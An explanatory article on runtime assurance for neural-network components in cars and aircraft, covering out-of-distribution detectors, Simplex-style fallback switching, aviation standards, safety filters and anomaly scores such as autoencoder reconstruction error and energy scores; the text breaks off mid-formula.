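# Runtime assurance for learning-enabled autonomous systems: out-of-distribution detectors and risk estimators as safety monitors

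## Why learned components need watching while they run

Runtime assurance means supervising an automated system while it operates, in addition to testing it beforehand. Safety monitors check the running system and, when they detect trouble, hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have better reason to trust. Engineers have long used such monitors on conventional machines. The current interest comes from neural networks, which now help cars, aircraft, underwater vehicles and robots perceive their surroundings, and sometimes steer the machines directly.

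A *learned component* is a part of an autonomous system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Much of the literature calls it a "learning-enabled component". A *monitor* is any component that watches the learned component during operation and reports whether the rest of the system can rely on it.

### A car that brakes from camera images

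*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) illustrates the problem with an emergency braking system built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from each camera image. A second component uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force so that the car stops between one and three metres short of the obstacle.

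The car starts roughly 100 metres behind a stationary vehicle, at 90 to 100 km/h. CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images with the setting between 0 and 20. The average error was 0.56 metres on test images and 0.54 metres on training images, well inside the one-metre margin. In one run under these conditions, the car stopped after seven seconds, 1.98 metres from the vehicle in front.

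In another run the rain grew heavier. After two seconds the rain setting passed 20 and the distance error began to climb. It reached almost 11 metres, and the car drove into the vehicle ahead. Rain in this simulation changes only the images, not the road's slipperiness or the braking distance, so the changed images alone caused the collision. No program crashed, and the code had no bug. The network did the same arithmetic as before, but on pixels unlike those in its training images, so the controller braked for an obstacle at the wrong distance.

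### What testing leaves open

The network probably needed more rain in its training data, which might well have prevented this collision. But it would also need examples of fog, low sun and mud on the lens. In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that some safety-critical data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, and that rain or fog in service can exceed the worst that the designers anticipated.

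More testing of the usual kind does not help much either. Developers typically gather one body of data, train the network on most of it and test it on the rest, which shows how well the network copes with new examples from the same source. Relying on that result means assuming that operation will resemble that source, which Hodge and colleagues call the "closed-world assumption". The figure of 0.56 metres was a good measurement for rain settings from 0 to 20, but it was no evidence about a setting of 40.

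Conventional software can also encounter unexpected situations, but its testers have a firmer basis for finding what they missed. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper by Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes how civil aviation engineers write requirements, refine them into a specification precise enough to test against, and trace every refinement back to the original requirement. For the most critical flight software, the DO-178C guidelines also demand tests that exercise every possible outcome of each decision in the code. If the tests have missed something, it will probably show up as a branch that no test has exercised.

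A network that finds obstacles has no precise specification, only examples. Goodloe asks what, apart from many gigabytes of pictures, would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, and a parked car seen from 40 metres away is not much easier to specify. Test coverage also loses most of its meaning, because testers can easily choose inputs that activate every neuron and learn little by doing so. Mathematical proof works on small networks but is hard to scale up, and it too needs a precisely stated property to prove. Testing on held-back examples provides, in Goodloe's judgement, a statistical argument at best.

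Goodloe accepts that some learned components can be checked. Engineers know how to specify collision avoidance between aircraft, so they can test a learned version against that specification. They can also have a monitor check in flight that a learned autopilot stays inside a permitted area. But a runtime monitor needs a specification too, and no rule exists for checking that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird.

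The braking car is in much the same position. If another part of the car could reliably measure the true distance, the controller could use that measurement instead of the network. A radar might provide a second estimate here, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Monitors for learned components therefore tend to rely on indirect evidence that an output is wrong, most commonly that the input does not look like the training data.

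### Changes of appearance and changes of content

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution behind the training data. Roughly, it describes which inputs occur and how often. Inputs unlike the training data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). *Distribution shift* occurs when the data in operation follow a different distribution from the training data. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds.

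Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs x, p(x), changes, while the relation between inputs and correct outputs y, p(y|x), stays the same. Heavy rain, for example, changes the camera image, but a vehicle 40 metres ahead is still 40 metres ahead. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The shift can also come from the car itself, as when its camera begins to blur, or from a change of country, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

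*Semantic shift* occurs when the scene contains something that the training data did not cover, such as a new type of traffic sign. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for cases where the definition of an existing label changes, which changes p(y|x).

A network may well still give correct outputs under a covariate shift, but a classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of signs cannot be right about a sign that is missing from the list. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about new classes in general.

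### Three sets of inputs

Phrases like "the conditions the car can handle" run together three things that safety engineers have to keep apart.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the written set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The term comes from the car industry. The European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for machine learning, and its definition covers environmental and geographical limits as well as the time of day. When a system fails in real conditions, people may have to revise its ODD quickly and by hand. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes how the operator temporarily withdrew its driverless taxis in November 2026 after several of them failed to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

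The training distribution is the second set, if one treats it loosely as the collection of inputs that resemble the training data. The third is the *model scope*, the set of inputs on which a given learned component is accurate enough. Guérin and colleagues define it for a network f, with Ω(x) standing for the true answer to input x, as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

For a network that outputs a distance, requiring exact equality would be too strict, so it makes sense to require an error below some tolerance, such as one metre. The scope is specific to one network, and retraining that network or changing its architecture will probably change the scope, even if the data and the ODD stay the same.

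Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the operational design domain (ODD), because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified, as safety authorities recommend. In their runway-detection experiment, however, only about 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside the ODD they had written for the task. The model scope covers most of the training distribution and extends partly beyond it.

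Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may never learn the sign from only a handful of training images. A network can also fail to learn a sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score sacrificed performance on that one. The braking car's collision could belong to either of the first two categories, with identical pixels and an identical crash. If the car's ODD excludes heavy rain, somebody used the car outside its limits, but if the ODD allows heavy rain, the developers left a gap in their training data.

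A learned component can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, though familiarity and correctness often go together. In the successful braking run, a speed-limit sign briefly made the images look unusual by Cai and Koutsoukos's measure, but the car still stopped where it should. Guérin and colleagues found the same on a larger scale with a standard image classifier. It was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, and still right on 80.4% when they brightened the images by a factor of two. At a factor of four, accuracy fell to 37.9%, so there is a limit to how much change the classifier can tolerate, but no natural threshold. Errors on familiar inputs are more worrying. The classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, and those are as familiar as inputs can be.

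A safety engineer would like to know whether the current input lies inside the model scope. Nobody can check this directly during operation, because doing so requires the true answer, which the car does not have.

### Two kinds of monitor

One response is to measure something that the car *can* compute. An *OOD detector* is a monitor that measures how much an input differs from the training data. Developers can build one from ordinary data, without any examples of failures, but its output is only an indirect measure of danger.

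A *risk estimator* outputs the probability or rate of wrong outputs, safety-rule violations or accidents. That is closer to what the rest of the system needs, since the same 11-metre error that wrecks a car at motorway speed may harm nobody at walking pace with a long empty road ahead. A risk estimator is harder to build, though, because developers need labelled failures or a model of how errors lead to accidents.

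A second experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos shows that an unusual input does not always lead to a crash. They monitored a network that steers a simulated car directly from camera images, on roads where an attacker had painted black lines to pull the car off course. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, and the car crashed in 69 of them. The alarms in the other 36 were correct, because the road was unusual, but they would have interrupted drives that ended without a crash. A risk estimator would have to distinguish those 36 episodes from the 69 crashes. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to do that from the images alone.

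Similar monitors are already in use on public roads, and one is under investigation. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, and the company added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined it in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system had failed to detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The system's miss rate can't be calculated from these crashes alone, because that would also require a count of the times it warned the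 driver early enough. The crashes were enough for the agency to upgrade the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

In its follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA puts somewhat less emphasis on ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may deal with. It asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how much time passes between the alert and the system disengaging, when the driver has to take over.

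Those intervals occur within a sequence of steps that most runtime assurance systems share in some form. A monitor converts an input into a score. A rule then converts the score into an alarm, or an estimator converts the evidence into a risk. Then a *fallback* takes over, such as a simpler controller, a manoeuvre like stopping, or, in Tesla's case, the person behind the wheel. A car keeps moving throughout these steps. In the successful run, the braking car was travelling at 26.9 metres per second when it started, with less than 100 metres to go.

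## How an alarm hands control to a safer fallback

Most runtime assurance systems contain two controllers and a switch. The untrusted controller is a learned component or relies on one, while the fallback is simple enough to verify. When the monitor raises an alarm, the decision logic switches control to the fallback, and in some designs it later returns control to the untrusted controller.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, other software or even a person. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe a case in which it was a student pilot. In May 2016, the student lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto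 GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS needed no information about what had gone wrong with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues count this independence among the main advantages of the design, since engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the safety system again. But Auto GCAS could rely on its measurements of the aircraft's motion, whereas the braking car gets its distance to the obstacle from the network that may be failing. This difference causes most of the trouble in applying Simplex to learned perception.

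### When to switch

A machine with momentum must switch to its fallback before it breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently satisfies the safety limits. The *safe set* is usually smaller and contains only states from which the controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it has already left the safe set because it can no longer avoid the collision.

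A popular way to catch such cases is for the decision logic to simulate the next few seconds with the untrusted controller in charge, and to switch only if the simulation ends in an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this does not guarantee safety either. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 26.9 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s² needs 26.9² / (2 × 6), or about 60 metres, to stop. A one-second simulation covers only 27 metres. If the gap is 50 metres, the simulation finds no collision, so the untrusted controller stays in charge even though braking can no longer prevent a collision.

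The remedy is to switch before the machine leaves the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. For this car, that means switching before the gap falls below 60 metres. The rule is safe, but Miller and colleagues also show that it sometimes takes control away from an untrusted controller that would have kept the machine safe. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to find a switching rule that left the untrusted controller in charge for longer in most of their simulated scenarios.

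All of these rules require an accurate estimate of the current state. If a network reports 71 metres when the true gap is 60, a switch set for 60 metres will happen 11 metres too late. A monitor instead uses indirect evidence, such as how unfamiliar the image is, which takes time to gather.

### A timing budget

The time a monitor takes to raise an alarm reduces the distance left for braking. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the same car is 100 metres from the stationary vehicle when rain begins to corrupt the distance estimates, and the monitor needs 0.93 seconds to raise an alarm. At 26.9 metres per second, the car travels 25 metres before the alarm. Braking takes another 60 metres, so the car stops about 15 metres from the vehicle.

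The car covers that margin in roughly half a second at its initial speed. If the switch takes one second longer, the car travels another 27 metres before it starts to brake. It then has only 48 metres for a stop that needs 60, and it hits the stationary vehicle at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h).

Rain may also make the road slippery, which the simulation in Cai and Koutsoukos's first experiment left out. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop. With the 0.93-second detection delay, it then crashes even if the switch is instantaneous.

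Handing control to a person probably takes more than half a second, since the person has to look up, understand the scene and find the brake pedal. NHTSA asked Tesla about this part of the time budget, specifically the time between an alert and the system disengaging. A verified automatic fallback is faster, but only if it is ready to act when the alarm triggers.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

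Aviation engineers have standardised this design in ASTM International's F3269-21 (2021), a standard practice for keeping aircraft systems within safe limits when they contain complex functions. The first edition (2017) dealt with the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The second, which ASTM lists as active, covers aircraft systems more broadly, although its drafters still had mainly unmanned aircraft in mind.

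Under the standard, a learned component is a "complex function", meaning anything that has not gone through the accepted assurance process for aircraft software and hardware. Designers surround it with four kinds of parts that have gone through that process. An input manager checks incoming data for plausibility and consistency. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both. A switch ensures that exactly one source controls the output at any time. One or more "recovery functions" serve as fallbacks.

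Designers also have to set two limits, one inside the other. Crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function, while crossing the outer limit means the whole runtime assurance system has failed. The gap between the limits must be wide enough to allow for everything in the timing budget, and ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

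A further requirement concerns where the system may operate at all. Designers work out the set of conditions D_M in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and the set D_RF in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is the overlap,

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M,

and designers must ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. An excellent monitor adds nothing in a place where no fallback works, and the reverse is also true.

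OOD detectors are hard to fit into this scheme because D_M includes only conditions in which designers can assure in advance that the monitor will detect misbehaviour. That assurance is hard to give for a monitor that compares camera images with training images, especially if the monitor is also a neural network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks more generally whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

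European rules are less settled. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first proposed AI rules, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

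*CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, treats out-of-distribution inputs as part of safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other air traffic. EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends the agency's work to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent, so a system in those operations could not rely on a pilot as its fallback. So far, European developers have proposals and guidance but no final AI rules.

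### A taxiing aircraft with four monitors

Steering an aircraft along a runway suits runtime assurance unusually well, because the aircraft can stop and can determine its position in several ways. Cofer describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace and its partners for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. They built their safety system around Deep Taxi, Boeing's autonomy platform. A neural network estimated the centreline's position from camera images and guided the steering. The safety system had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it more often than necessary.

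Three of the monitors estimated the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, without using the network. The preferred one added up velocity readings from GPS. Another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and could also correct the GPS estimate. An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations when neither of the others was available. A selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" used it to issue a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. The team generated both the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

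The fourth monitor was effectively an OOD detector, since it checked whether the network's input was representative of its training data. Its role was to help the aircraft recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT, while the evidence for intervening came from direct estimates of position. This division seems sensible where such estimates exist, because an unfamiliar image alone need not stop an aircraft that is demonstrably on the centreline.

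To provoke a failure, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The slides don't count unnecessary stops or late interventions, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would. The team also chose a defect tied to the time of day, which does not affect GPS. The monitor that looked for the painted line might well have performed poorly in some of the same lighting.

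The SLOW command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. In the car example, halving the speed to 13.5 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 60 metres to 15 and the distance covered during detection from 25 metres to 12.5. The system can therefore slow down on weak evidence and wait for better evidence before it stops, so a false alarm causes a delay rather than a halt on an active runway.

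### Changing the command instead of switching

Switching replaces the untrusted controller's command entirely. A *safety filter* changes the command as little as it can. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, give the usual form. If u_des is the command that the primary controller wants, the filter sends the closest command u that satisfies the safety constraints:

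minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here h measures how far the machine is from the edge of its safe set, and α is a function that grows with h and equals zero at the edge. The constraint lets h shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance. With 6 m/s² of braking available, α(h) equal to h per second, and the car travelling at 26.9 metres per second, the filter would allow some acceleration at a gap of 100 metres. It would require gentle braking of at least 1.6 m/s² at 80 metres and full braking at 60 metres. If the primary controller was already braking hard enough, the filter would change nothing. This is much smoother than suddenly switching to emergency braking at 60 metres.

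But the filter needs the true gap to calculate h. It works well when engineers trust the measurements but not the controller. If the measurements are wrong, it enforces a safe distance from the obstacle's measured position rather than its actual one. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticize existing filters for assuming either perfect knowledge of the state or an estimate of known accuracy.

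### Acting on the riskiest possibility

One way to handle a possibly wrong estimate is to act on the worst plausible case. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) call this perception correction in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Before operation, they use data to learn which true states could have produced each output of the perception network. During operation, the system uses a risk function to pick the most dangerous of those states, and the controller acts as if it were the real one. If the network reports a vehicle 40 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 30 to 45, the controller brakes for a vehicle at 30.

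Tests of the method simulated a cruise control system that used cameras to follow the lane and keep its distance from the car in front, in several kinds of weather. The uncorrected system violated its safety requirements in 45 scenarios. Correction made 33 of these (73%) safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. The correction grows and shrinks with the uncertainty, so there is no need to decide when to raise an alarm.

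Miao and colleagues attribute the failures in the other 12 scenarios to the learned sets, which did not always contain the true state. Guarding against the worst case within a set offers no protection if the true state lies outside it, and a set learned from data is most likely to be too small in unfamiliar conditions. The method also requires experts to name the relevant environmental factors in advance. It probably works best alongside an OOD detector, which could flag weather unlike that in the data used to learn the sets.

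### Planning so that a retreat always exists

The other approaches take the fallback for granted, but Sinha and colleagues warn that executing it naively can create new hazards. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision can land, but landing on a busy road would be dangerous.

Their method extends *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then replans. At every step, their controller makes two plans. One pursues the task using the network's estimate of the state, allowing for ordinary errors. The other assumes that the network has failed and uses only the measurements that remain reliable, such as the drone's orientation and velocity. This second plan must reach a *recovery set* within a fixed number of steps. A recovery set is a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network, such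 as standing still on the ground away from the road. The controller may take an action towards its goal only if it could still reach the recovery set afterwards.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. It slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it found a path that would let it land on the far side if its vision failed. Then it crossed. A controller that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed crashed in the unsafe strip. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the alarm.

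Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings. Without protection, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. In the protected aircraft, the monitor had to trigger a fallback, braking to a stop, before the network's errors exceeded 1.3 metres sideways or 7 degrees in heading. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather. With the tolerated risk of failure set at 10%, the protected aircraft never left the runway in the tests, and in more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

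A generous allowance for ordinary errors makes the controller more cautious all the time, because it has to stay safe under larger errors, while a tight one triggers the fallback more often. The guarantee also depends on the remaining sensors staying accurate throughout. That assumption is easy to accept for a taxiing aircraft that needs only a speed measurement to stop, but a machine that has to keep moving needs much more information from its reliable sensors.

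### Giving control back

An alarm may be brief, as when a car drives through a cloud of spray, and a machine that stays in its fallback long after the alarm ends is not much use. ASTM requires the safety monitor to support a return to the complex function, normally once its output is back within the trigger threshold, but accepts that a return may be impossible or undesirable. For example, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system returns control to the pilot when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

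A score that hovers around its threshold can make control switch back and forth, which engineers call chattering. The car might brake, release the brakes and brake again several times in a few seconds, using up its margin without stopping. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching and requires them to ensure that the changeover causes no harmful jolt.

The standard fix is to make it harder to give control back than to take it away. A designer can set a lower score threshold for giving control back, or require the score to stay low for several seconds first. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep using the safety system's output until a specified criterion is met. The fallback-safe controller of Sinha and colleagues is stricter and never returns control after a fault.

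The caution is also justified because a low score may mean either that the network has recovered or that the detector has missed a problem. The Collins design eases this difficulty because its position monitors still measure the cross-track error independently. If an OOD score is the only evidence, designers may be wiser to stop the machine and ask a person.

### When the fallback is no safer

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help, so its fallback has to be another way of flying that works in the traffic, terrain and weather that caused the alarm. In the second phase of the DARPA programme, the Collins team worked on keeping an aircraft "well clear" of other traffic. In the design Cofer presented in 2020, a conventional avoidance function was ready to replace the neural network, while a monitor tracked the traffic and could also check the outputs of both the network and the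 conventional function. The fallback has to solve much the same problem as the network. It would presumably be safe but less efficient, since there would be little reason to use the network if the fallback were just as good.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind another one. They gave the network several fallbacks. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, the test aircraft's own safety trips could switch off both the network and the filter, and a pilot on board could take over at any time. They also limited the test to daylight and good visibility. These precautions make sense for an experiment, but an aircraft in routine service would lack many of them.

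A fallback can also fail together with the component it replaces. If a car's backup controller gets its distances from the same rain-covered camera, switching to it doesn't remove the error. ASTM therefore allows recovery functions to use only data that the input manager has checked. Plausibility checks may not be enough, since a distance of 51 metres is as plausible as one of 40. Braking as hard as possible avoids the problem because it needs no distance measurement, though it may surprise the driver behind.

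In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Their separate backup for perception uses no machine learning. It groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This protects the car against errors in its neural networks, but one of those networks also uses lidar, so a faulty lidar could cause errors in both that network and the backup.

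Tests in a car park used two monitors. The first compares the objects found by a camera network and a lidar network within a zone that depends on the car's speed, steering and braking distance. When the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it, the camera network reported a truck and the lidar network reported no vehicle. This disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The second monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data, and it stopped the car in front of a person lying on the road. After the perception network was retrained on a recording of that scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

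In both tests the response was an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues say they have not yet validated the automated switch to the fallback perception. That test matters because a program that recognises pedestrians as cylinders could have trouble with someone lying down, like the person on the road. They tested each monitor separately and report no error rates. They plan to test the full sequence on public roads.

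## Scoring how unusual an input is

An OOD detector reduces the many thousands of pixel values in a camera image to a *nonconformity score*, a single number that the monitor can compare with a limit. The score grows as the input looks less like the training data. It has no natural unit, so a score of 20 is meaningful only when the monitor compares it with the scores of ordinary images, usually from a calibration set that developers kept out of training.

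Some scores depend only on the input, while others depend on the monitored network's internal values or output. Dario and colleagues want to reserve the term "OOD monitoring" for the first group, since an unusual value inside a network may come from an unusual image or from a mistake in processing an ordinary one. Most of the literature uses the term for both groups.

### Ranges for simple image properties

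The simplest score in Dario and colleagues' runway-detection experiment uses four properties of each image: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a probability curve to each property across the training images and marked off the extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. During operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four properties has an extreme value. This method requires little computation and no network training, and an engineer can see at once which property caused the alarm.

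Ranges work well when something changes the whole image. The monitor rejected about 19% of the ordinary test images, and 99.8% of the same images after Dario and colleagues added a small amount of noise. Blur was harder to detect. With a medium amount of "frosted" blur, the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same as without blur, although the share of images on which the runway detector made an error almost doubled, from 20% to 39%. The blur evidently left most images inside all four ranges. A strange object on the runway would probably also leave an image inside the ranges, because it changes little of the image.

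The monitor also checks each property separately, so an image passes if all four values are ordinary, even if that combination never occurred in training.

### Redrawing the image

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and redraws the image from that list. If developers train it only on familiar images, it should redraw those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original image and the redrawn one can serve as the score.

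For the braking car, Cai and Koutsoukos used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over possible compressed versions z, and its decoder redraws the image from a random sample of z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − D_KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)],

where the average E runs over samples of z. (The loss, which training minimises, is the same expression with its sign reversed.) The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p(z). It stops the encoder from scattering the compressed images arbitrarily, so that nearby samples decode to similar pictures. If x′ is the redrawn image, the score is

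‖x − x′‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on the same images as the distance network. Because each sample gives a slightly different picture, the monitor redraws every image several times. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, five redrawings took about 19 milliseconds, ten took 37 and twenty took 75, while the distance network took 4. The car's camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds, so the monitor would fall behind with twenty redrawings.

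Irrelevant details can have too much effect on a VAE's score. In the successful braking run, the speed-limit sign raised the score because the VAE could not redraw it accurately. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) suggest weighting the errors with a *saliency map*, an estimate of how much each part of the image contributes to the network's output. Errors in redrawing a sign then count for less than errors in redrawing a vehicle. However, this makes the score depend on the monitored network. If rain causes that network to rely on the wrong part of the image, the map may also give that part too much weight in the score.

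Autoencoders can also make the opposite mistake and redraw a very strange input almost perfectly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain this with an example. Suppose all the training points lie on the diagonal line between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the autoencoder compresses each point to its position along the diagonal. It redraws both (1.5, 1.5) and (1000, 1000) perfectly. The point (1, 2) is far closer to the training data, but it comes back as (1.5, 1.5) and so gets a higher score than (1000, 1000).

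Bouman and Heskes prove that, at any distance from the training data, there are inputs that a fully trained linear autoencoder reconstructs accurately, so a monitor that relies on reconstruction error will miss them. Practical autoencoders are not linear, but many behave almost linearly outside the region their training data cover. In one experiment, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for images that it reconstructed unusually well. They found one that looked like none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training image.

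These were ordinary autoencoders, not VAEs, and the researchers deliberately searched for failures, so the experiment does not measure how often a detector monitoring a car's camera would miss unusual images. But it is hard to show that a particular autoencoder is free of the problem. Bouman and Heskes saw blind spots appear and disappear with the choice of digits, the random starting weights, and even from one pass through the training data to the next. A developer could test an autoencoder on every strange image available and still not find its blind spots.

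### Distance to a centre

*Deep support vector data description*, or deep SVDD, avoids redrawing altogether. A neural network φ with weights W converts each image into a point, and training pulls the points for the n training images towards a fixed centre c. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_ℓ ‖W^ℓ‖².

The second term penalises large weights in every layer ℓ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². Familiar images should land near c and unfamiliar ones further away.

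A network can make the first term of this loss zero by sending every image to c, but its scores are then useless. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos set c to the network's average output before this stage of training and left out biases, the constants that networks normally add in each layer. With biases, the network could output c without using the image.

Deep SVDD is fast, taking about 2.2 milliseconds per image in the braking car, less than the distance network itself. It can still suffer a partial form of the same failure, because training teaches the network to ignore differences between familiar images, and some of those differences may matter in unfamiliar ones. It also outputs only a distance, whereas a VAE produces a picture that an engineer can compare with the original.

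### Confidence and energy

The remaining scores come from the monitored network. The oldest of them in common use applies to classifiers, which produce one number, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using a classifier's largest class probability as a measure of familiarity, so one minus that probability can serve as a nonconformity score. The score needs no extra training and almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its score as a baseline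 that is still not trivial to beat.

However, networks can assign a very high probability to one class even when the input is strange. The 2016 paper warned that this probability is misleading when taken at face value, even though it tends to be higher for familiar images. This happens partly because the formula depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with two classes produces logits of 12 and 4 for a familiar image and 5 and −3 for a strange one. The difference is 8 in both cases, so the classifier assigns the first class a probability of 99.97% both times.

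The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k).

In the same example, the energy is about −12 for the familiar image and about −5 for the strange one, and the higher energy marks the stranger image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows the same pattern in two real images. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for one from an unfamiliar dataset, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

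The energy score takes as little computation as softmax probability, but it still relies on unusual images producing small logits. Ordinary training does not ensure this, since it only teaches the classifier to tell the known classes apart.

### A Mahalanobis distance by hand

Just before producing its output, a network represents the image as a list of numbers called *features*. A simple score is the distance from these features to the average features of the training images. Unlike ordinary distance, the *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for how features vary together.

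Imagine a network with only two features, one that follows the brightness of the sky and one that follows the brightness of the road. Among the training images, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also have a correlation of 0.9, because sunshine brightens both. If f is the list of features, μ the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how closely they move together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

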